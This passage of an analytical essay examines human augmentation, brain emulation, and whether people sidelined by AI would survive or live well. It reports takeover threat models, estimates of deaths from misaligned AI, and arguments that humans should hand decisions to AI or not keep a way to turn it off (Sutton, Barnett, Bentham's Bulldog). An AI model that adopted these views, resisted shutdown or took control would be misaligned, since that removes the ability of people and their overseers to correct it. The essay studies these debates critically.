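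People don't seem to be limited by how fast they can move their fingers. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded spend about as long studying it beforehand as they do turning it from memory. If movement were the bottleneck, the studying would take far less time.

Today's implants are slower than healthy hands. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 device that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits/s, and a 2023 device that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits/s if calculated the same way as for the typist. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient had moved a cursor at 8 bits/s. These speeds can transform the life of someone who can't speak or move, but they give a healthy person no advantage. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant maker Paradromics,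 even Angle accepts that human perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits/s.

Suppose a company's AI systems write a million-word record of one week's decisions. At five characters a word and about one bit per character, the record contains about 5 million bits. A person reading at 45 bits/s would need 31 hours to read it, and an implant wouldn't help much if the limit lies in the brain.

The limit might be less strict than it looks. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans. But he expects diminishing returns from bigger implants. More electrodes could detect a word someone is about to say, but also words she is only considering or trying to suppress, and she would still need time to confirm which ones she meant. He also doubts that anyone could upload a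 skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the learner's own hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes.

Slow communication doesn't in itself remove influence. A president could stop a war with a single bit of information, such as a yes or no, but the difficulty would be learning enough to know when to do so.

### Selected and edited children

Genetic selection would produce more able people instead of improving existing ones. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often yields several embryos, and parents can test their DNA before choosing one. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score for intelligence is roughly

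r · s · i(n),

where s is the spread in genetic potential among siblings, r is the accuracy of the test, from 0 to 1, and i(n) is how far the best of n embryos exceeds the average, measured in standard deviations.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed that genetic differences in IQ among a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it with a perfect test would add about 11.5 points, the figure that *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes from their table. Going from ten embryos to a thousand would only about double the gain.

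Real tests are far from perfect. In simulations by the geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues, reported by Medical Xpress (2019), choosing among five embryos added 2.5 points. In 2025 the company Herasight began offering a test that it says adds 6 to 9 points, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author discloses a conflict of interest. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* says this kind of test can add at most about 6 points with ten embryos.

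| Estimate | Embryos | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect test | 2 | 4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect test | 10 | 11.5 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect test | 1,000 | 24 |
| Carmi's simulations, 2019 | 5 | 2.5 |
| *Science fictions*, ceiling for this kind of test | 10 | 6 |
| Herasight's claim, 2025 | 5 | 6 |

According to the critique, a person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. A 6-point gain would therefore be hard to notice in a single child. But if everyone gained 6 points, the share of people with IQs above 145 would rise from about 0.13% to 0.47%, which could mean several times as many exceptional scientists.

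They would arrive late, however, because a child conceived today will turn 20 in 2047, five years after the AI researchers' median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

They saw more potential in making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Laboratories could then select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat, without waiting for anyone to grow up. In theory, this could raise a trait by several standard deviations, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. For IQ, each standard deviation is 15 points. The main obstacle is that scientists cannot yet reliably make such eggs and sperm in humans. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, and the resulting children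 would need another twenty years to become adults.

Gene editing is at an even earlier stage. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. It aims to correct mutations that cause inherited diseases, but US law forbids using edited embryos to make babies. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui spent three years in prison after announcing in 2018 that he had made babies this way. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that about 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss new reproductive technologies, and that there was clear interest in engineering smarter children. That would be much harder than correcting one faulty gene, because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most of them with tiny effects.

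### Advantages that a genius would lack

Even a person far more intelligent than anyone alive today would have only one body and 24 hours in a day. An AI company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow, as OpenAI did when it set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Training 10,000 human mathematicians would take decades.

Computer chips are also faster than neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip performs billions of steps. A program may need many more steps to think than a brain does, so this doesn't make it think ten million times as fast. But engineers can speed up a program by using better chips, and they have no similar way to speed up a brain.

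AI systems can also pool what they learn. If a thousand copies of a model each handle different legal cases, developers can use that experience to train one new model and then copy it. A thousand lawyers have to explain their cases to one another in words, at the slow rates that Zheng and Meister measured. Implants could not simply transfer knowledge from one lawyer to another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way, as Bostrom argued in a passage summarised in *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*.

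Emulations are the only augmented humans discussed here that could copy themselves and run faster. But even they would find it harder to pool their experience. After a year apart, two copies of one person would have different memories, and nobody knows how to merge those into a single working mind.

### How close is whole brain emulation?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides brain emulation into two largely independent problems, scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working program.

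A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion. Hundreds of scientists, helped by AI and volunteers, took six years to map the fly's brain, and researchers expect the mouse to take another 10 to 15, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing of its connections would cost another $7–21 billion. Human checking would be more than 95% of the total, and better AI could remove much of that expense. The *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping one neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

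A map of the connections between neurons doesn't show how the neurons behave. No one has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in an animal's brain, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes this lack of data as a bigger barrier than computing power. It suggests that scientists could emulate an insect's brain within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain will take a few decades.

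AI might shorten that wait by doing the research, but AI that could solve such a hard problem could probably do most other important work too. Emulations would then enter a world that AI was already running, unless people held AI back until emulations were ready.

### A world run by emulations

The economist Robin Hanson imagined the opposite order in *The Age of Em* (2016), where emulations, or "ems", arrive before any other AI that can replace people. Employers keep copying the most productive workers until most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. Because anyone can make another copy, wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so.

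Ordinary humans can't compete for work in this world, so they live away from the crowded em cities on the returns from property and shares they already owned. If a human parliament took a month to debate a law, a typical em would live through 83 years before the vote. Humans might own part of the em economy but still be unable to follow it, much less direct it.

Recent progress in AI makes Hanson's order of events look unlikely. His scenario is still useful because the new rulers have human memories, habits and loyalties, yet everyone else loses their influence. Humans can lose influence to descendants of their neighbours in much the same way as to machines.

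### If only some people can keep up

If augmentation worked for only a few people, power would concentrate among them, and everyone else would lose their influence to other humans instead of to AI.

Embryo selection already shows how unequal access could arise. IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States, where it accounts for 2–3% of births, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. The genetic tests also work best for people of European descent, because most of the available genetic data comes from them. Herasight estimates that choosing among five embryos can cut a child's risk of diabetes by 47% for a European couple, but by only 29% for an African couple. The gap is wider for educational attainment. Emily Merchant, a researcher quoted by UC Davis, says the most recent genetic score explains about 15% of the differences in attainment among unrelated white Americans and almost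 none among people of colour.

New technologies often become cheaper. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs around $100 now. But IVF has barely become cheaper in 25 years. Even when prices fall, a poor family that gains access twenty years late is a generation behind. Public funding would help, and Israel already pays for IVF for anyone who wants it.

A head start in emulating brains would matter far more than one in enhancing embryos. A few extra IQ points wouldn't let one family dominate a country. But the first person to become an emulation could make thousands of copies of herself. If a rival took a year to catch up, each copy would do a thousand years of work in that time, at the speed Hanson considers typical. She, her government or the company that owned the computers could use that lead to take control.

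Making augmentation available to everyone would remove this inequality, but it could leave people with little real choice. Parents who would rather conceive naturally might feel obliged to use IVF so that their child could keep up with classmates. The mother would have to take hormones for weeks and undergo minor surgery, with no guarantee of success. Workers could face similar pressure to get a brain implant, just as the freight company had to drop its human checks when its rivals did. Emulation would demand much more, because today's methods for mapping a brain in full detail require cutting it into thin slices. Someone who doubted that the resulting program would be her would have to choose between keeping her influence and, as she saw it, staying alive.

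Governments could ban the most dangerous procedures, though a country that did so alone might fall behind. The pressure to augment also depends on whether augmentation works. A law student with an implant might outperform her classmates and still have nothing to add to an AI lawyer's work. People would then sacrifice health and freedom to compete with each other for rank, while AI made the important decisions.

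### When does a changed person still count as human?

The amount of hardware in someone's head is a poor guide to whether their decisions reflect human judgment. A deaf person with a cochlear implant is as human as anyone else, and a politician with no implant may just repeat what an AI tells him.

Jiang's account of communication suggests a better test for implants. He argues that society can treat a decoded brain signal as someone's own statement only if that person recognises it, confirms it and can take responsibility for it. If an implant predicts how a judge will rule and issues the ruling before she has thought about the case, the implant has made the decision, even if its predictions are usually right. The judge would still be making the decision herself if the implant found the relevant precedents and she then weighed them.

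Emulations are harder to classify because they could edit their own minds. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person would be a mostly aligned AGI "in a sense", since she would start out with human values, but warns that she would also be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. She might remove her need for sleep, then her boredom, then her affection for slower people, and approve of each change at the time. Competition could push her further, as in Bostrom's 2004 scenario of uploaded minds. No single edit would clearly mark the end of human influence.

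Her approval can't settle the matter, because each edit could also change what she approves of. A more informative test would be whether her earlier self, knowing the full result, would have endorsed all the changes. That is hard to check, though someone could at least ask a stored copy of that earlier self. Whether her new life would be as valuable as a human one is a separate moral question.

Suppose an emulated finance minister sets taxes for a country of unaugmented people. Whether she is human may matter less to them than whether they can overrule her. They might agree that she is human and still have no influence if they can't understand her budget or vote her out. Even with annual elections, a minister who thought a thousand times as fast as her voters would experience a thousand years between votes.

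## Would people who had been sidelined survive, and how would they live?

Citizens who couldn't overrule an emulated minister might still live very well, or they might be unable to afford food. Kulveit and colleagues call the first outcome relative disempowerment and the second absolute disempowerment.

Imagine a woman in a mid-sized town under relative disempowerment. State payments and a few shares give her more to spend than a doctor earns today. AI finds her illnesses early and cures most of them. Crime is rare, officials don't take bribes, and she teaches pottery to people who prefer a human teacher. She also sits on the town council, which decides where the park goes and which languages the school teaches, but not whether the reservoir upstream will cool a data centre. Parliament could vote on that, but it follows the advice of the AI systems that run the energy supply.

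Under absolute disempowerment, the economy might still be booming, but AI companies outbid people without augmentation for land, energy and materials. Manufacturers stop making bulky goods for these people because selling to machines is more profitable. Products and services that mostly take thinking to produce stay cheap. People without augmentation could have nowhere to live, even if they have endless entertainment, AI friends and drugs that reliably lift their mood.

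| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Dividends or state payments, perhaps far above today's wages | Too little to buy land, energy and materials |
| Health | Better medicine than today | Good medicine may exist, but food and clean water may be unaffordable |
| Law | Less crime and corruption, with AI drafting and applying the rules | Rules that nobody can follow or contest without AI |
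| Work | Optional, mostly where customers want a person | None that pays enough to live on |
| Local decisions | Parks, schools, festivals | Few, and the state can ignore them |
| Global decisions | Votes that change little | None |

### Why keeping people alive would be cheap

Compared with everything an advanced AI civilisation could use, people need very little. The Earth has a radius r of about 6,370 km and orbits the Sun at a distance d of about 150 million km. It catches light over a disc of area πr², while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

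πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Human bodies need only a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Each runs on about 100 watts, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of that sunlight. Farming, heating and hospitals take much more, but all the energy people use today, roughly 20 terawatts, is only about a ten-thousandth of it.

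Sparing people would mainly delay an AI that wanted to spread through space, because expanding as fast as possible would probably wreck the climate or consume the planet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that even preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth.

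The astronomy is consistent with this. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. He adds in a comment that the expansion of the universe puts about one more out of reach every few years. A year's delay would lose less than one galaxy in 4 billion, but that could still be billions of stars, and an AI that cared about the number of stars rather than the share might not consider the loss small.

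To argue that people could live well on such a small share, Nesov looks at how humans treat animals. Humans mostly let species die out when saving them would be inconvenient or take a lot of resources, and they mistreat farm animals as a side effect of getting meat and milk. But sparing people would take few resources, and AI that had no use for them would gain nothing by treating them badly. Nesov's argument requires AI to care about people only slightly, which he compares to how humans would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if they could save it safely and with almost no resources.

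Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligent AI could build a rival to it, so the first would be safer without them. Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent AI guards per person would cost little more than keeping that person alive. People could then live in something like a closely guarded retirement home.

Even if humanity survived, the people alive today might not. Nesov accepts that a stingy enough AI could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

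### Why cheap may not be enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of sunlight to the same share of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. If he gave that much to every possible cause, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them.

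Critics replied that Arnault does give to charity, and that people would only be asking to keep sunlight they already have. Someone who ignores a stranger's request for $77 might gladly pay $77 to avoid wiping out an inhabited planet. Yudkowsky intends the comparison only to show that wealth doesn't lead to generosity unless the owner wants to be generous. He is right about that, but the comparison gives no reason to think AI would lack the slight concern Nesov's argument requires.

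Even AI that cared slightly about people might let them die if it was in a hurry. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it hoped to gain by about 0.4%, which is about 4 million times as much as a billionth. It might also never get around to helping. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, though he thinks AI probably wouldn't have this problem.

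Competition could make even a short delay a serious disadvantage. Suppose two AI systems each double their industry every month, and one stops for a month to move people to safety. Its industry would then be half the size of its rival's. Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, called this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Apart from such conflict, he thinks killing everyone would gain AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources.

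Soares thinks it moderately likely that AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but it might build what it considered a better version and get rid of the original humans.

If people lost power through ordinary economic competition, the price of land and energy would threaten them long before anyone enclosed the Sun. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models energy demand growing 15% a year if AI drives it and 2% a year otherwise. Starting from 20 terawatts, demand would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 60 years at the faster rate and about 450 years at the slower one. Well before then, AI companies would need a lot of land or power stations in space.

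Critch and Tsimerman imagine a future in which robots take over the land. The robots have gained legal rights and outnumber people as voters. In more and more regions, solar panels are a more profitable use of land than crops. People protest in vain, and most of them starve within a few years of the world giving up farming, although nobody set out to kill them.

This could happen even if everyone's income rose. In the earlier example of wealth growing at different rates, people became 9,100 times richer in 50 years while other wealth grew 70,000-fold. If land prices rose as fast as that other wealth, people could afford only 13% as much land as at the start. They could buy vastly more of anything that AI could produce more of, but they might struggle to buy a field. In this way, relative disempowerment could become absolute. Landowners could refuse to sell, and governments could reserve land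 for food, but only while the law still protected them against richer bidders.

Individual people have been economically dispensable before. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes pre-industrial economies in which land was scarce and the population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive. Losing one worker made almost no difference to anyone else's living standards. But landowners still needed workers as a group to plough their fields. That need protected workers, and AI would remove it.

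### Deaths with and without a takeover

Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI seized effectively all power.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including extinction |
| AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people on average, if industry hasn't caused extinction |
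| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people on average, including extinction |

He counts someone as dead if AI uploads them or changes them beyond recognition in a way they wouldn't accept even after reflection.

The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether AI would have any motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%. AI might care about people, or it might expect others who care, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for saving them. He thinks slight motives would fail about 20% of the time, so they would save people in roughly 70% of cases. One commenter puts the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%, so with the same failure rate, slight motives would save people in only about 10% of cases. Yudkowsky and Soares are also pessimistic, and If Anyone Builds It's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping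 us alive?* calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. No one has observed AI with this much power, so these numbers are guesses about its motives.

They also don't carry over directly to gradual disempowerment. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes cases in which AI gains power by paying or trading with people and mostly keeps its deals. Such a transition would avoid the deaths from a violent seizure of power, and AI that kept its promises might also keep paying pensions. But if many AI systems were competing, none of them might be able to spare humanity, even if they all preferred to.

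Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that competition among AI systems would protect people no better than competition among humans protects monkeys. Monkeys survive largely because many humans want them to. If AI systems did not aim to keep people alive, extinction might still take years. In 2025 Mowshowitz quoted the AI safety researcher Davidad, who expected an irreversible loss of control within 1–5 years but extinction only in 10–20, because robots are hard to build. If those estimates are right, people could live in comfort for a decade or more after permanently losing control.

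### Pensioners, conquered peoples and animals

Pensioners are the most reassuring comparison, because they show that people can live well for decades without working, as long as others honour their claims to an income. But pensioners use farms and hospitals that would exist anyway because workers need them too. If machines did all the work, farms and hospitals would exist only to serve people who don't work, and someone would have to keep choosing to run them.

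Kulveit and colleagues compare sidelined people to Indigenous peoples in North America, who lost control of a continent and still produced remarkable art. But the comparison describes the survivors, after disease, war and forced removal had killed a great many others. Yudkowsky uses the same history to make a darker point. Europeans could gain from trading with Native Americans but could gain more by taking their land, so comparative advantage didn't protect Native Americans. The colonists were also human, and some of their descendants came to recognise the displaced peoples as equals, which AI might never do.

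Endangered species are the closest analogy for Nesov's argument, because they can survive if powerful beings care about them and protecting them takes few resources. However, conservation usually aims to save a species rather than each animal. A park ranger may shoot some deer to protect the rest, and AI could preserve humanity while letting most people die. But unlike endangered animals, people can explain what they want, make agreements, and ask for protection before they lose power.

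Kulveit and colleagues use cattle to illustrate how people might live in an economy run by AI, dependent on a system that feeds and houses them but that they can't understand or influence. But farmers feed cattle and crowd them into sheds for profit, and AI that had no use for people would have no reason to do either. Soares expects the number of cows to collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat more cheaply. The comparison fits better if AI systems still needed people's votes, signatures or attention, because they would then have reason to keep people alive and to manipulate them.

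### How long could it last?

Sidelined people could avoid extinction if AI still needed them, or if those who controlled the resources were willing to pay the going price to keep them alive.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to study the protection that comes from being needed. In the model, an AI system that helps people gives up resources it could have used to copy itself. Copies of the same system share weaknesses, so a single failure can disable many at once, and people then choose which to restore. If they favour systems that have helped them, helping works like insurance, and helpful systems can spread even if they have no concern for human welfare.

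This protection fails if people can't tell which systems are helpful, or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself. People may also stop checking carefully, because it takes effort and benefits even those who don't do it. Even if AI continues to help, the harm it causes can outweigh the good as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. The human population then shrinks, so people can restore fewer systems and AI has even less to gain from helping them.

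In the model, the human population doesn't reach zero if AI can't restore itself, because AI's numbers then fall too. If AI can restore itself, the human population may keep falling until nobody is left. These results depend on Lo and Zhao's assumption that AI working only for itself harms people. The basic model also leaves the outcome to natural selection, whereas real developers choose which systems to copy. Lo and Zhao consider such control separately and find that helpful behaviour can fade once it ends.

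Once AI no longer needs people, their survival depends on its concern for them, which would have to last through every later generation of AI. If that concern had a 1% chance of failing each year, people would have a 37% chance of surviving a century, or 90% if the yearly risk were 0.1%. Nesov thinks AI systems that coordinated well could prevent their values from drifting and keep people safe indefinitely. Competing AI systems that kept replacing one another with faster successors would find this much harder, and sidelined people could do nothing to help them.

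## Would it be a catastrophe if people were sidelined but lived well?

Suppose AI systems always cared about people, and everyone could expect to live as comfortably as the pottery teacher. The blog No Set Gauge, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, pictures the best case as a "much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil. In that world, everyone has a great standard of living and perhaps lives forever, but people without much capital, and maybe even those with it, can pursue their ambitions only within their own social circles. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* treats the loss of human agency and of the potential for social change as a bigger concern than inequality between people.

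To judge the loss of influence on its own, we can imagine a world without inequality. Nobody is poor or mistreated, the courts are fair, and people can study, travel and worship as they like. They can have anything except the power to change where civilisation is going. Anyone who calls this world a catastrophe has to explain what is wrong with it besides poverty or danger.

### What would happen to the rest of the universe?

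One answer is yes, because humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential. Ord and Bostrom define an existential catastrophe by the potential it destroys, so a world where people live comfortably can qualify. In the test world, people keep the Earth, while AI systems decide what to do with almost everything else. If humanity's potential is what people could choose to make of the future, very little of it remains.

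In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a disappointing future could be a bigger problem than the risk of not surviving. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could. The expected value is 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to only 10%, while making the future as good as possible, without changing the odds of survival, would raise it to 80%.

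People could waste the universe as easily as AI could, so we can't use this arithmetic to decide who should be in charge. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog shares this concern and concludes, in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), that people should hand over most high-stakes decisions to such AIs. He guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable moral theories would be worth less than 10% of one guided by the right values, and that a future nobody steers towards any moral goal would be worth less than 10% of the compromise. He expects human control to lead to the unsteered future.

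Bentham's Bulldog reasons that the answers to some very hard questions could decide nearly all of the future's value. For example, philosophers disagree about whether creating an extra life that is only slightly happy makes the world better. On one theory, filling space with such lives might be the best possible outcome, and on another it might be worse than leaving space empty. Most people never consider such questions, and he doubts they would act on the answers if AI found them. He compares a human veto over wise AI to letting an amateur veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

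However, nothing settles a dispute about ethics the way winning a chess game shows whose moves were better. Bentham's Bulldog wants philosophers to assess AI's moral reasoning, and AI to prove itself in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, before it governs. But if the AI then reached a conclusion that most philosophers found monstrous, they might not be able to tell whether it reasoned better than they did or had made a mistake.

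Tom Davidson makes a more modest case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving decisions to them with putting a ten-year-old in charge of big ones. He argues that well-aligned AI could decide better and also increase people's effective control, because more of what they wanted would happen. If a town wants a clean river, for instance, a competent agency gives its residents more control over the river than they would have with buckets and nets. But this argument supports AI that carries out human wishes. It doesn't defend the test world, where nothing would change if people wished for a different future.

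The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, illustrates the difference with parents who hire a security guard. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what those values protect. People could stop doing the work and still direct it, as the parents do, but in the test world they are protected without directing it, like the children.

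Carlsmith's main worry is that good values might lose out no matter who starts in charge. Some competitions harm everyone in them, so the competitors have a reason to agree to stop. But he also imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would fall behind, and the locusts would have no reason to agree to stop, because they like burning galaxies.

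Carlsmith isn't sure a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and if any intelligent mind that reflects on itself is conscious, there would be plenty of consciousness. He is more doubtful that there would be pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak. A reader commenting on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* similarly doubts that competition would favour friendship, play or democracy. Preventing a locust world could require limits on which minds anyone may create and how fast those minds may expand. Carlsmith finds such control frightening too, because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation, but he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of it. Sidelined people would have no say in whether or how anyone imposed these limits.

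### Could AI be a worthy heir?

Some people would welcome AI as humanity's successor. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future AI our "mind children" in 1988. Robin Hanson, who imagined the world of ems, points out that our biological descendants would probably also have values we would find alien. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that values will change a great deal, and compares locking in today's values to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society.

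The AI market researcher Dan Faggella organises meetings about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. At one in New York in September 2025, described in Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a former member of Congress said that AI could be just a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Richard Sutton, who won computing's highest award, compares AI to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

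Matthew Barnett, who expects wages to eventually fall below subsistence, holds a more careful version of this view. He defends only peaceful disempowerment, in which humanity's share of wealth and influence shrinks but AI doesn't kill people, impoverish them or take away their rights. We let children grow up, gain legal freedoms and become powerful, and he sees no reason to refuse a sufficiently sophisticated AI the same freedoms just because it isn't biological.

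Barnett imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them. If the child develops a wish of its own, even a harmless one like collecting paperclips, they may brainwash or replace it. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks much of AI alignment follows the same logic. He also argues that AI with lawful ways to pursue its goals would have less reason to rebel. He would grant AI these freedoms gradually, since people know far more about how children turn out than about how AI will.

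Barnett's comparison is less convincing about how AI first gets its goals. Developers can't avoid shaping those goals, and giving a new mind kind motives is different from overwriting the wishes of an existing one. His argument is stronger as a case for giving AI a share of influence, but people in the test world have no share left. A grown child gets one vote, and the parents keep theirs. But AI can copy itself, so if each AI system had a vote, whoever made the most copies would win every election. With 8 trillion AI systems voting, 8 billion people would hold about 0.1% of the votes.

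*Why I am not a successionist* bases its objection to replacing humanity on loyalty to one's own kind, like the loyalty that makes people prefer their relatives to strangers with similar traits. This loyalty is a natural reason to oppose extinction, but it is less clearly a reason to oppose the test world, where everyone's relatives are safe and well. It would count against that world only if it included wanting people to run their own lives, as most parents want their children to.

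### Is it bad to live at someone else's mercy?

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be terrible however kind the computers were. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of what the weaker one wants.

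On this view, someone can be dominated even if no one ever interferes with them. Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Citizens can be free under a government, but only if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people living under a superintelligence to try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners.

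He doesn't think a guarantee of good intentions would help. As long as AI could harm people if it wanted to, they would depend on it not wanting to. They would be free only if it couldn't act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. A limit could also backfire, because AI with fixed motives might be stuck with a mistaken idea of people's interests.

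Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that if we should reject friendly AI just because it would dominate us, we should also hope that God doesn't exist. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. People who would nonetheless welcome such a God can't reject friendly AI on that ground alone.

Luck also describes two futures in which a decadent humanity decides to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and the aliens die. In the other, the AI saves them. The second is clearly better, so he concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while still being stopped for the right reasons. In support, he cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children proper care and intimacy without some power to dominate them.

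The example of the aliens shows that domination can be worth accepting, and Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become AI's pets. But the example justifies only a power to prevent atrocities. The police can stop a murder without deciding the rest of the town's future, whereas the AI systems in the test world decide nearly everything.

Barnett replies instead that the rest of humanity could already easily kill any one person and take their property, yet most people don't live in fear of this because the law protects them. One reader asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a law to keep humans out of their forests. This protection also depends on police, judges and neighbours who are roughly our equals and would be vulnerable themselves if the law collapsed. AI systems might have no such reason to uphold laws that protect people.

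If people cannot be AI's equals, the alternative is to make the unequal relationship as good as possible. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued for "healthy asymmetric" relations like those between parents and children, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*. Schaeffer (2025) reports in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, a set of notes on the same workshop, that Ngo had earlier sketched an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable counted. He was now trying to combine it with modern ideas of equality, and said there was a lot of work to do. *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* also starts from an unequal relationship, but rejects a future in which AI tends humanity as a gardener tends a garden.

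A good parent's power shrinks as the child grows up, but the gap between people and AI might only widen. A closer comparison may be an elderly mother with very capable children. They may manage her savings and arrange her care, but in a healthy family she can still refuse an operation or insist on staying in her house. By this standard, people could accept a much smaller role than they have now, as long as they kept a real veto over what happened to them.

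Bentham's Bulldog suggests a division of space that might provide one. People would have full control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, and AI would decide what to do with the rest. Most people care much more about what happens near Earth than in distant galaxies, so both sides could get most of what they wanted. The deal would answer Sparrow's objection only if people had some recourse if AI broke it.

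### A good life without being needed

Some people fear that the test world would feel empty. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), accepts that automation weakens the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If AI cures every disease, nobody can have the satisfaction of discovering a cure. He suggests that people could find achievement in games instead, where the point is to overcome a difficulty. Chess shows that this can work, since millions of people still play it and train hard to improve, decades after a computer beat the world champion.

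In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which technology has made human effort unnecessary even outside work. A pill might replace exercise, and a robot might look after a child better than its parents. He still thinks several things could make life good, including pleasure, rich experiences, activities people enjoy for their own sake and goals they set for themselves. Traditions and relationships could also give people tasks that no machine can do for them, such as keeping a promise to sing at a friend's wedding.

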